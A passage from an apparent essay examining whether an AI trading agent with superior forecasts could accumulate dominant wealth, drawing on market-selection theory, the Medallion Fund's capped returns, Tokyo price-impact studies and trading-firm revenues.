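The result depends on complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible state, directly or by combining contracts. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that selection for accurate forecasters can fail in incomplete markets. Attitudes to risk can then affect who survives, and in one example an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Real markets are very incomplete. An agent may be sure that a privately owned company will fail but have no way to bet on it. Governments can also restrict betting, and *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether people with conflicting beliefs are better off under borrowing limits and similar restrictions.

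Total wealth must also stay bounded, or at least not grow too quickly. Massari, citing a 2008 paper by Yan, explains that in a growing economy people's attitudes to risk affect how much they save, so the better forecaster may lose to someone who saves more. This danger seems small for an agent whose owner withdraws nothing.

Human traders also die, which may help explain why the best forecasters among them do not already own everything. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new people keep entering the market, and those with the most accurate beliefs die before they have time to profit from them. Rich people who were right in the past set the prices. An AI agent could avoid this if its owners and their heirs kept it running, although new entrants would still bring in wealth it had not yet won.

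A very large crowd can also beat a good forecaster by luck. *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari, 2014), a preliminary draft, compares skilled traders, who learn the chance of A from experience, with an unlimited number of stubborn traders, whose fixed beliefs cover every possible chance. Whatever happens, some stubborn traders will have held almost exactly the right belief from the start. If everyone is less averse to risk than a logarithmic trader, the stubborn group saves more to exploit what its members see as bargains, and the skilled group vanishes, though nobody can know in advance which stubborn traders will win. With logarithmic utility, both groups survive.

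### Rivals who learn or stop betting

The others in the two-state example lose everything because they keep believing that A has a 0.5 chance, after hundreds of rounds in which it happens about 60% of the time. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders who learn. Suppose the others follow Bayes's rule and begin 99% confident that the chance is 0.5 and 1% confident that it is 0.6. This is equivalent to investing 1% of their money in the agent's strategy at the start and leaving it there. That 1% grows as fast as the agent's own wealth, so the agent can never multiply its wealth relative to theirs by more than 100. If it starts with a millionth of the total, its share never exceeds about one ten-thousandth.

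Other traders may start by giving equal weight to every possible value of the probability. They learn the true value too slowly to survive against an agent that already knows it, but their share of the wealth shrinks extremely slowly. The agent's wealth relative to theirs grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the agent would need more than a trillion rounds to go from a millionth of the total wealth to half.

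The agent would do better in a real market than in this example, which makes it unusually easy for its rivals to learn. The traders here face the same question in every round and only have to learn one number. A real agent would forecast a company's profits one day and a harvest the next, and its rivals would have to learn how it makes its forecasts.

Rivals who can see the agent's trades may copy them. Massari finds that copying whoever has earned the most works almost as well as being the leader, provided the lead does not change too often. If two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other, the copier always switches a little late, and these delays eventually ruin him even if trading costs nothing. Copying works best when one agent is always ahead, so that agent has a strong reason to hide its trades.

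Other people can also stop betting against the agent. A trader who takes the market price as his belief invests 51% in A when A costs $0.51, and he gets back what he put in, whichever state occurs. Someone who holds an index fund, which owns a little of everything in proportion to market value, does roughly this. If such people own 80% of the wealth, the agent can win only the other 20%, however good its forecasts are.

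The agent itself may also be slightly wrong. Easley and colleagues simulated a market in which the true chance was 0.7. One trader followed Bayes's rule but considered only chances of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. His rival used a slower method of learning but had 0.7 among its options. They started with equal wealth. The Bayesian held at least half of the wealth about half of the time in the first 10,000 rounds, but his rival held nearly all of it almost all the time in the second half of the million-round simulation. Even a Bayesian who considers the right hypothesis fails to settle on it if he makes small random errors in weighing the evidence, even if those errors average zero. An agent with a small error could still stay rich for a long time. Against a rival with the correct model, that time is at most roughly proportional to one over the square of the error, so halving the error allows about four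 times as long.

Like Blume and Easley, they assume that traders ignore the effect of their own orders on prices. This is reasonable for small traders but not for an agent that owns half of everything. Such an agent would probably bet less, because large bets would correct the pricing mistakes it profits from.

### Why anyone would trade with the agent

People who know that the agent forecasts better than they do have good reason not to trade with it. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey made this argument precise in 1982 with their no-trade theorem. The theorem assumes that traders agree beforehand on how likely everything is and how to interpret evidence, and have already made every trade that usefully spreads their risks. Each trader then receives private information. If all the traders are rational and risk-averse, and all know this about one another, nobody makes any further trades because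 of the new information.

Suppose the agent offers $52 for a drug-approval contract whose owner would sell only to make a profit. The owner knows that the agent would make this offer only if its information suggested that the contract was worth more than $52, so the offer is a reason to keep the contract. If he accepts anyway, the agent has to consider that he may know something it doesn't. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both expect to profit once each has taken the other's willingness to trade into account. The price may still jump to reflect the news without the contract changing hands.

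This theorem doesn't apply to traders in the selection models because, in Massari's words, each of them "agree[s] to disagree" with the rest, keeping their own beliefs whatever the others do. In real markets, some people also sell because they need cash, or buy because they want insurance against a bad harvest. Economists often represent people who trade for reasons other than information as "noise traders". *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) calls the existence of such agents a theoretical hypothesis. An honest agent needs to trade with people who have reasons other than information, or with people who are stubbornly wrong. Those who pay for cash or insurance get something useful and may be content to keep paying, but they are unlikely to stake all their wealth on it in every round.

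According to the argument Shiller recounts, better-informed traders must make some profit to pay for their research, though the no-trade theorem seems to leave them none. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reveal only part of what informed traders know.

If the agent can do the same research far more cheaply than people, it can trade until prices are slightly too accurate for human research to be profitable, and keep the difference between their costs and its own. On this reasoning, its profit would depend on what the market now pays for research rather than on the total wealth of everyone in it. It could earn more only by discovering things that people could not find out however much they spent.

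### Models with AI investors

Song and Jain's *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?* (2022) applies survival analysis to a model economy of traditional investors and AI investors, in which the AI investors predict the future more accurately. In the model, greater accuracy does not guarantee that the AI investors beat the market in the long run. Depending on the market's structure and parameters, they may even go extinct. One reason to expect this is that accuracy is only one of the two terms in the survival index. The finding is theoretical and does not include an estimate of how likely extinction is in an actual stock market.

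*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives its AI traders a harder task. Human traders each receive a private, imprecise signal of what an asset is worth, while the AI traders see only the price and learn by trial and error how to respond to it most profitably. The AI traders all learn the rule that a rational person without private information would follow. The most sophisticated humans, who use both their signals and the price, always earn more than the AI traders. Humans who ignore the information in prices earn less than the AI traders only if there is little noise trading and the private signals are neither very precise nor very vague. As more AI traders adopt the rule, each one's profit falls towards zero.

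An agent with a forecasting edge resembles the informed humans in this model more than the AI traders, because it knows something that the price does not yet fully reflect. But if other companies ran equally capable systems on the same public data, those systems would tend to place the same orders, and the price would move before any of them had bought much.

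## The Medallion Fund: very high returns on a capped sum

The Medallion Fund is the closest real case to a trader whose edge lasts for decades. James Simons's company, Renaissance Technologies, started it in 1988 with $20 million, and computers choose and place its trades. By 2019, it had earned $100 billion in trading profits, mostly for the company's own employees, according to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*. The fund stopped growing at about $10 billion because Renaissance pays out the profits. If a large edge and reinvestment were enough for dominance, such a fund would by now own much of the world.

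### The record

Medallion's yearly returns became public in 2019 through Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. From 1988 to 2018, they averaged 66.1% before fees and 39.2% after them. In December 2019, Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* that $100 would have grown to $398.7 million over the 31 years, before fees and with every gain reinvested. That is a compound rate of 63.3% a year. The same $100 in the American stock market would have become $1,910. Cornell also considered an investor who knew every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills and always held the better of the two. Even that investor would have ended with only $331,288, according to *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020).

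Cornell found no common risk that could account for the returns. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* reports that he estimated the fund's beta at about −1.0, so it tended to do well when shares did badly. In 2008, for example, it made 152% before fees. Shares beat cash over the whole period, so a fund with a beta of −1 should have earned less than cash. Medallion's alpha was therefore even larger than its return above cash. Cornell concluded that superior trading was the only remaining explanation, and that returns this large stretched even that "to the limit".

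Renaissance does not publish Medallion's results or positions, so outsiders cannot check most of this or measure the risks the fund took. The published figures also differ in places. For 2016, *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) gives a return of 25% after fees, whereas the profits reported in Zuckerman's book imply about 36% after the fund's charges of 5% of assets and 44% of the remaining profits.

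The record as a whole is still credible. Outside investors had money in the fund until about 2005, and *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reported a return of 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 to 2006. A US Senate subcommittee that investigated the fund's taxes in 2014 provided a partial outside check. It found that 60 of the fund's contracts with two banks had made profits of about $34.2 billion, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*. Those contracts would account for roughly half of the fund's profits from 1999 to 2013, which add up to about $66 billion in Zuckerman's book.

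Later reports suggest that the edge lasted. The blog Of Dollars And Data puts the compound return from 1988 to 2021 at 62% a year before fees and 37% after them. When Simons died, Fortune (2024) reported an average of almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023. That is about the same as the average up to 2018, so the next five years were probably about as good as the earlier ones. Reports on Renaissance's returns in 2026 give figures only for its other funds.

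### Right slightly more than half the time

Medallion holds thousands of bets at once on prices rising or falling, each for anywhere from seconds to a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. Simons compared the method to growing wheat on thousands of acres, where a single stalk hardly matters.

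Suppose a trader wins $1 with probability 0.51 and loses $1 otherwise. The average profit per trade is 2 cents, with a standard deviation of almost exactly $1. Over n independent trades, the expected profit grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n.

| Independent trades | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
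| 100 | $2 | $10 | 54% |
| 10,000 | $200 | $100 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | almost certain |

After 100 trades, the trader can hardly tell this edge from luck. After a million, an overall loss would require a result 20 standard deviations below the average.

The trades must be independent for this to work. If every pair of trades has a correlation of 0.0001, the standard deviation after a million trades is about $10,000 instead of $1,000. The trader is no safer than someone who makes about 10,000 independent trades.

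Medallion's trades seem to be far from independent. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) estimates the fund's Sharpe ratio at about 2.7 by fitting a formula for growth under partial Kelly betting to its yearly returns. With equal stakes and a 50.75% success rate, about 33,000 independent bets a year would produce that ratio, but Renaissance made 26 million to 39 million trades a year, according to the Senate investigation. Many of these were probably parts of the same bet, and others must have won or lost together.

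The gain on each trade is so small that trading costs could wipe it out. If a typical position moves by 0.5% before the fund closes it, being right 51% of the time yields an average of 0.01%, or $100 on a $1 million position. A trader who pays more than $100 to open and close that position loses money on average, despite being right more often than wrong. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who commented on Cornell's paper, therefore suspects that Renaissance is exceptionally good at keeping its trading costs low. The published returns before fees already have trading costs deducted.

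Leverage turns these small gains into large returns. Institutional Investor reported that Peter Brown, the other co-chief executive, told the Senate subcommittee that without borrowing, the models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". According to the subcommittee, Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar of its own. With $18 of positions per dollar of capital, a 66% return on capital requires the positions to earn only 3.7% plus the cost of borrowing, but a 5.6% fall in their value would wipe out the capital.

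Even so, the fund seems to have bet much less than Kelly's rule allows. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* puts Medallion's leverage at about 7% of the Kelly amount. If Medallion held $18 of positions per dollar of capital, the full Kelly bet would have been about $265 per dollar, and a 0.4% fall in the value of those positions would have wiped out the fund. Simons and his colleagues, like Thorp, had good reason not to trust the formula that far.

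Part of the leverage came from contracts called basket options, which also lowered the owners' taxes. Banks bought and sold the shares on orders from Renaissance's computers, while Medallion owned an option on the whole basket. By holding the option for more than a year, the owners could claim the lower tax rate on long-term gains, although many of the trades inside it had lasted only minutes or seconds. In 2021, Simons and other Renaissance executives agreed to pay up to $7 billion to settle a dispute with the tax authorities over this treatment. An agent that had to pay the higher rate every year would compound its wealth more slowly, though the dispute does not cast doubt on the fund's forecasts or its returns before tax.

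### Three replies to Cornell

Zuckerman found the returns "less perplexing" than Cornell did. In a statement quoted by Whyte, he pointed to ample, cheap leverage, which lenders offered because the fund's results were so steady. He also mentioned better staff and data, and the firm's willingness to limit the fund's size. Leverage explains the size of the returns but not their steadiness, since borrowing multiplies gains and swings alike and leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged. Thorp's earlier record implies a Sharpe ratio of about 2, not very far below Medallion's 2.7, yet he earned only about 20% a year. Much of the difference between their returns may therefore come from how much they borrowed.

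A hedge fund consultant who reviewed Cornell's paper objected to comparing Medallion with investment funds. He sees it as a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, much like Hudson River Trading, whose algorithms made about 5% of all American share trades in 2014. No one would be surprised if a software company earned $7 billion a year with $10 billion of equipment, or expect it to earn $70 billion with $100 billion of equipment. On this view, a high return on capital mainly shows that something other than capital limits the profit.

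Calvello (2020), in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, objected to Cornell's assumption that human reason must be able to explain investment results. He compared it to the beliefs of sixteenth-century theologians whose worldview had no place for the Americas. He argued that self-learning AI systems had already produced superhuman results in board games and medicine, and that people who thought markets were too noisy for such systems had no evidence.

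A trading method can work without anyone being able to say why, but Calvello offered no evidence that Medallion used self-learning systems of this kind. The fund was already earning more than 50% a year in the early 1990s, long before such systems existed. In 2007, Renaissance had more than 200 employees at its research campus, about a third of them with doctorates. Medallion is therefore better evidence of what people can do with computers than of what a machine can do alone.

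### Why the published rate never applied to growing capital

Renaissance stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in 1993 and had returned nearly all outsiders' capital by about 2005. It kept the fund at about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and between $9.5 billion and $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. Harvey said that the firm pays out whatever profit it makes.

The published compound rate assumes that all profits stay invested. At 63.3% a year, $10 billion would grow about 18,200-fold in 20 years, to roughly $180 trillion, which is more than a third of all the household wealth in UBS's report. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, calculated that at about that rate the fund's original $20 million would have become $78 trillion by the end of 2018. The fund's yearly profits, as listed in Zuckerman's book, add up to about $104.5 billion.

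Guo and Liu instead counted the first $20 million plus the later profits attributable to it, as if the owners had kept every payout in cash. This sum grew by 31.8% a year before fees over the whole period, by 51.8% a year in the first 14 years and by 19.1% a year in the last 17. Their method understates what the owners could have earned by investing the payouts elsewhere. It also gives a lower rate the longer a capped fund lasts. For example, a fund that earns 50% a year on a fixed $100 and pays out the profit grows by 41.4% a year on this measure over two years, but by only 19.6% a year over ten. Guo and Liu also estimated that Simons's own fortune, including what he had given to charity, grew from about $14 million in 1988 to $26.2 billion in 2020. That is 25.6% a year after fees and taxes, though the starting figure is a rough guess.

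From 2002 to 2009, Medallion earned an average of $4.2 billion a year before fees, or 81% of its capital. From 2010 to 2018, it had nearly twice as much capital and earned $7.1 billion a year, or 72%. The rate of return fell only slightly, so these figures do not prove that $10 billion was the fund's capacity, the amount of capital beyond which a strategy earns no additional profit. The comparison is also imperfect because the first period includes the financial crisis, when the fund did unusually well.

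The payouts are stronger evidence. Owners who could earn 70% inside the fund had a strong reason to leave their money there, because, as Rekenthaler observes, their other options were likely to be much worse. They presumably took it out because price impact would have left little extra profit on more capital. Some may also have wanted to spend the money or spread their risks, but that would hardly explain why the fund paid out nearly everything, year after year. LTCM had returned capital in 1997 while keeping its positions, which raised its leverage, whereas Medallion's payouts kept its capital from outgrowing its trading opportunities.

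The cap on the fund's size keeps its high returns from compounding into dominant wealth. Suppose Medallion went on earning $7.1 billion a year, and its owners invested every payout at 7% a year, the same rate at which the world's wealth was growing. Each payout would then keep a constant share of that wealth, but each new payout would start with a smaller share than the one before. Even if the owners paid no taxes and spent nothing, all the future payouts together would never exceed about 0.02% of the world's wealth.

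### The funds open to outsiders

Renaissance also tried to make money on a much larger sum. In August 2005, it opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), which buys American shares and holds them for months or longer. Simons said this fund could in theory manage up to $100 billion, and a commodities fund he started in 2007 could manage another $50 billion. RIEF had reached $25.6 billion by September 2007, but BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* later reported that the firm's three outside funds together held only about $26 billion. In mid-2025, the whole firm managed about $46 billion.

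| Period | Medallion | RIEF | Institutional Diversified Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% after fees | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% before fees | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| January to October 2026 | no published figure | 12.3% | 22.4% |

The comparison for 2018 exaggerates the difference, because fees would have reduced Medallion's return to about 40%. The 2026 figures come from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. They are good, but very unlike Medallion's, and the outside funds have also had very bad years. By 17 April 2020, they were down 7% to 9% for the year, about 17 to 19 percentage points behind Medallion, according to Institutional Investor (2020). By October, they were down 20% to 27%. Renaissance told clients that they could expect models trained on past data to behave abnormally in an abnormal year, and clients withdrew $5 billion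 from December to the start of February. Medallion reportedly gained 76% in 2020.

Part of the difference comes from how long each trade lasts. A fund that holds each position for six months can make about one twenty-sixth as many successive bets as one that holds each for a week. With the same edge on each bet and the same number of positions, its Sharpe ratio is about one fifth as high. Longer trades can absorb more money, but their returns are much less steady, which makes heavy borrowing harder to sustain.

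Renaissance thus earned very high returns on $10 billion and fairly ordinary ones on larger sums, even though it had many of the same advantages in data and staff in both cases. This is probably the best evidence in the company's history that an agent could not keep its growth rate as its capital multiplied. It isn't conclusive, because an agent that ran many copies of itself might find short-lived opportunities that Renaissance missed. But to invest even 1% of the world's wealth this way, the agent would need to find roughly 500 separate sets of opportunities as large as Medallion's.

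### Precedent or survivor

Other quantitative firms also limit their size but have not matched Medallion's returns. D. E. Shaw has returned profits to clients in some years. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026) reports that D. E. Shaw's main fund gained 18.5% in 2025 and its Oculus fund gained an estimated 28.2%. Citadel, which combines computer models with human traders, has also returned profits, and its flagship fund gained 10.2% that year. Even with every profit reinvested, growth of 18.5% a year would be slightly slower than Thorp's record, which was already much too slow for dominance.

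Medallion seems very unlikely to be merely the luckiest of thousands of unskilled funds, studied because it succeeded. After its first two years, its worst annual return before fees was 31.5%. Even if an unskilled fund had an even chance of doing at least that well in any year, which is a very generous assumption, its chance of doing so 29 years in a row would be about 1 in 540 million. With 10,000 such funds, the chance that any of them managed it would be about 1 in 54,000.

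Survivorship bias matters more when someone uses Medallion to predict how another skilled trader will do. By April 1989, the fund had lost about 30% from its peak, and Simons halted trading over the objections of James Ax, the mathematician who ran it. A different decision might have ended the fund before its best years. Its later success inspired many imitators, but neither Cornell nor the people Whyte interviewed could name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long. Medallion shows that an edge can last for decades, but it gives little reason to expect that a good forecaster will usually find one.

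Renaissance has had to protect its trading methods from competitors. Harvey thinks that low staff turnover has helped to keep them secret, though he expects competitors to discover them eventually. In 2003, Renaissance dismissed two researchers after they refused to sign non-compete agreements. They joined a rival, Millennium Management, and reportedly made it $100 million. Renaissance sued them. They denied taking trade secrets, and in 2007 Millennium agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million.

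A fund can also look like a precedent until shortly before it fails. The former AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded Situational Awareness after publishing a widely read forecast of AI progress. By 2026 the fund had grown to $45 billion, more than four times the size at which Renaissance capped Medallion. In July of that year it lost 67% as semiconductor shares fell and its lenders demanded more collateral, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to repay the banks.

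## Tokyo order records and Jane Street: how much trading profit there is

Renaissance seems to have capped the Medallion Fund because larger orders would have moved prices against it. The most detailed evidence on how strongly orders move prices comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which gave researchers nearly eight years of records that identify the trading desk behind each order. We can use their measurements to estimate the most profit an agent could make from a forecast of a given quality. The revenues of Jane Street, other trading firms and banks are a separate check on how much trading profit there is.

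### Why traders split large orders

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose the cheapest 1,000 shares on offer cost $100.00 each, the next 1,000 cost $100.01 and the 1,000 after that cost $100.02. Someone who buys 3,000 shares at once pays an average of $100.01 each and uses up all three offers, so the next buyer must pay more.

For the most liquid shares in Tokyo, the offers at the best price typically amount to about one ten-thousandth of a day's trading, according to *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025). An order for 1% of the day's volume is a hundred times as large. A trader who bought that much at once would have to pay steadily higher prices, so he splits the order into pieces and waits for new sellers between them. In Tokyo, such an order usually consisted of about ten pieces, roughly two and a half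 minutes apart, while an order for 10% of the day's volume took about 90 minutes. Waiting also makes it harder for other traders to notice a large buyer.

Splitting a large buy order lowers the trading cost but does not eliminate it. Each piece pushes the price up, and part of that increase remains when the next piece arrives, so later pieces start from a higher price.

### The square-root law

Researchers at the French hedge fund Capital Fund Management described the usual pattern in 2011. The average price change between the first and last pieces of an order is

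I = Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the volume traded in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of the price's daily swings) and Y is a constant close to one. As Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets*, pointed out, buying one hundredth of a day's volume therefore moves the price by about a tenth of its daily volatility. If the volatility is 2%, the price rises by 0.2%. An order four times as large moves it by twice as much.

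The first quarter of that 1% order raises the price by 0.10%, and the last quarter adds only 0.03%. The buyer still pays more for the last quarter, on average 0.19% above the starting price compared with 0.07% for the first, because the earlier purchases have already raised the price.

Their evidence included nearly 500,000 of the fund's own futures trades from June 2007 to December 2010. The best-fitting power of Q was 0.5 for some contracts and 0.6 for others. Earlier studies found values from 0.4 to 0.7. That range matters for large-scale trading because making an order a hundred times as large multiplies its impact by about 6 with a power of 0.4 and by about 25 with a power of 0.7.

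### The Tokyo survey

In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) examined every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 4 January 2012 to 2 November 2019. The exchange's owner supplied the data, including codes that let the researchers follow individual trading desks. Most earlier studies used records from a single fund or broker, whose trades might be unusual.

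They treated a desk's successive purchases of the same share as pieces of one large order, and did the same for sales. They then compared the size of each large order with the accompanying price change, keeping only shares with more than 100,000 such orders. A system upgrade in September 2015 changed the desks' codes, so they counted each share separately before and after that date, which gave 2,299 estimates of the power.

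The estimated power averaged 0.489 across shares, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To find out how much of this spread was chance, Sato and Kanazawa simulated markets in which the power was exactly one half. The simulated estimates also averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The method therefore slightly underestimates the power, and the corrected average is 0.500. Most of the differences between shares look like sampling noise, though real differences of about 0.03 are still possible.

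The pattern also held for individual traders. Among 1,293 desks that each placed at least 10,000 large orders, the average power was 0.493. The estimates varied more from desk to desk, but again by about as much as the simulation predicted. So it is unlikely that some traders had a way of executing orders to which the law did not apply at all. The constant Y averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.50 across desks, so a value of one is reasonable for rough calculations.

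The survey covers one country, and its results are averages. During any single order, unrelated events may move the price far more than the order does. Most orders were between 0.1% and 1% of the day's volume, and few reached 10%, so the law is much less certain for an agent that wants to buy a whole day's volume.

### Kyle's linear model

Economists had long expected a different pattern, in which doubling an order doubles its impact on the price. In a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985, one trader knows what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for other reasons. Dealers see only the total of all the orders. When that total is large, they infer that the informed trader is probably buying, and they raise the price in proportion to the total. The price reacts less when there is more noise trading, because the informed trader's orders are harder to detect.

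The two patterns give very different costs. Suppose that an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.2% in both.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Square-root impact | Linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.63% | 2% |

Under the square-root law, small orders cost more than a linear rule predicts and large orders cost less. This helps an agent with a lot of money, though its impact on prices still grows with every order it adds.

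Tóth and colleagues explain the square-root law by how many people are willing to trade at each price. Few sellers remain near the current price, because buyers quickly accept their offers, and more are willing to sell at higher prices. If the number of shares for sale at a distance u above the current price is bu, raising the price by Δ takes Q = bΔ²/2 shares, so Δ = √(2Q/b), which is the square-root law. The explanation is incomplete, because Maitrier and colleagues report that the law holds for orders about 300 times smaller than the smallest for which a more precise version of the theory predicts it.

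### Does the buyer's information matter?

Maitrier and colleagues conclude that price impact is essentially mechanical. In Kyle's model, the price instead moves because other traders think a buyer may know something. If that were the whole explanation, an agent might reduce its costs by making its orders look uninformed. Maitrier and colleagues tested that explanation with Tokyo records from 2012 to 2018, for 100 of the most heavily traded shares and funds. They shuffled the traders' identities at random and joined the orders that now appeared to come from the same trader. These artificial large orders had the same square-root impact as real ones, even though no one had planned them.

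They trace it to two effects. The impact of each piece is proportional to the square root of its size, and it then fades in proportion to one over the square root of time. Suppose a trader buys N pieces of size q at regular intervals. What remains of their impacts adds up to roughly

√q × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 2√(qN) = 2√Q.

This is why it makes little difference to the total whether the trader uses ten pieces or a hundred.

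The shuffling test is strong evidence that a buyer's price impact does not depend on what that buyer knows, but weaker evidence that information plays no part at all. Orders in Tokyo are anonymous, so dealers who feared informed traders would have to treat every purchase with the same suspicion, and shuffling the names afterwards would not change the result. Either way, the agent pays about as much to trade on an excellent forecast as others pay to trade on a poor one.

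### The largest profit from one forecast

An agent should go on buying as long as the next share costs less than the agent expects it to be worth. Let e be the agent's edge, as a fraction of the price. After it has bought Q, the price has risen by Yσ√(Q/V), so the agent should stop when

Yσ√(Q/V) = e, or Q/V = (e/(Yσ))².

The last share it buys earns nothing, but it bought the earlier ones for less. The average of a square-root curve is two thirds of its final height, so price impact takes two thirds of the edge and the agent keeps one third. Its largest profit is therefore

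eQ/3 = Ve³/(3Y²σ²).

With Y = 1, a volatility of 2% and an edge of 0.2%, the most profitable order is 1% of the day's volume. For a share that trades $1 billion a day, that is a $10 million order. The edge on it is worth $20,000, but price impact reduces this by about $13,300, leaving the agent about $6,700. If the edge doubles, the most profitable order becomes four times as large and each dollar earns twice as much, so the profit is eight times as high.

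The $10 million is the agent's capacity for this forecast. An order twice that size would earn only about $2,300, and one of $22.5 million would earn nothing. An agent with $10 billion can therefore make no more from this forecast than one with $10 million.

Mistakes about the edge also cost more than they did for Kelly's gambler. If the gambler overestimated his edge by half, his money still grew about three quarters as fast as it could have. An agent that makes the same mistake buys 2.25 times the best amount and only breaks even.

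The next table assumes that the agent has a new forecast for each of 1,000 shares every trading day, and that each share trades $1 billion a day. Few shares trade that much, so the second assumption is generous.

| Edge | Best order as a share of daily volume | Profit per order | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | $830 | $0.2 billion |
| 0.2% | 1% | $6,700 | $1.7 billion |
| 0.4% | 4% | $53,000 | $13 billion |
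| 0.8% | 16% | $427,000 | $107 billion |

These are illustrations, and the last row goes beyond the orders common in the Tokyo data. The choice of Y also matters because the formula squares it. Using the average across shares, 0.84, would raise the profits by about 40%, while using the average across desks, 1.50, would cut them by more than half.

The calculation also ignores the cost of selling. An agent holding a contract that pays out on a fixed date can wait for the money, but one holding shares usually has to sell them, which pushes the price down. If selling moves the price as much as buying does, the most profitable order and the profit from it both fall to a quarter of what the calculation gives.

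An agent can invest far more money when it has a large edge on a slow forecast. Suppose it correctly thinks that a share is 5% too cheap. Under the formula, it should buy more than six days' worth of trading. Buying at a tenth of each day's volume would take about three months and earn roughly $104 million on a share that trades $1 billion a day. The Tokyo studies don't show whether the law holds over three months, because Maitrier and colleagues joined orders only within a single trading session. Slow forecasts also allow fewer independent bets a year, which is partly why Renaissance's outside funds had less steady returns than Medallion.

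The formula also casts doubt on the slow route to dominance. An agent that held 1% of the world's wealth and kept its growth rate 0.30 a year above everyone else's would have to earn about $2.3 trillion a year. If it traded 1,000 different stocks and made a new forecast for each one every day, it would need an edge of about 2.2% each time, and its best order in every stock would be larger than that stock's total trading for the day.

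### Skill measured in dollars

Most mutual funds do not beat the market after fees, and those that did well in the past usually fail to keep doing so. In 2004, Jonathan Berk and Richard Green used limited capacity to show that this pattern would appear even if some managers were very skilled, as long as investors were quick to notice. Many people had concluded from the pattern that the managers had no skill.

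Suppose a manager can beat the market by 5% with a very small fund, but loses one percentage point of this for every $1 billion she trades. She charges a 1% fee. Investors keep adding money as long as they expect to beat the market after the fee. They stop when the fund reaches $4 billion, because it then beats the market by 1% and the fee takes all of that. The manager collects $40 million a year.

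She would make more from the market by actively trading only $2.5 billion. At that size she would still beat it by 2.5%, a gain of $62.5 million. She could put any additional money in an index fund and charge her fee on that too. Medallion's owners took a simpler approach, returning outsiders' money and keeping the profits themselves.

So a percentage return is a poor measure of skill. In 2015, Berk and Jules van Binsbergen proposed measuring it by the money a fund takes from the market, which is its return above the market before fees, multiplied by its size. A fund that beats the market by 20% on $100 million takes $20 million, while one that beats it by 1% on $10 billion takes $100 million. Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average mutual fund took about $3.2 million a year, and that differences in skill lasted up to ten years.

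This measure also suits the question of dominance, which depends on how many dollars an agent could take from markets each year and whether that amount could keep growing.

### What trading firms and banks earn

Jane Street is a New York firm that trades with its own money. Much of its business is market making, in which a firm continually offers to buy and sell the same asset and earns the small gap between its two prices. It also bets on prices and holds long-term investments. With about 3,500 employees, it made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). That is more than five times what Medallion earned in an average year from 2010 to 2018. India's securities regulator accused Jane Street in 2025 of manipulating prices in India,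 which the firm denied, so it is disputed whether all of its past profits were honest.

Non-bank trading firms, including Jane Street, together took in $114 billion from trading in 2025, and banks took in another $260.7 billion. These figures come from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, via the Financial Times and Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). The total of about $375 billion is roughly 0.07% of the $518 trillion of household wealth in UBS's report.

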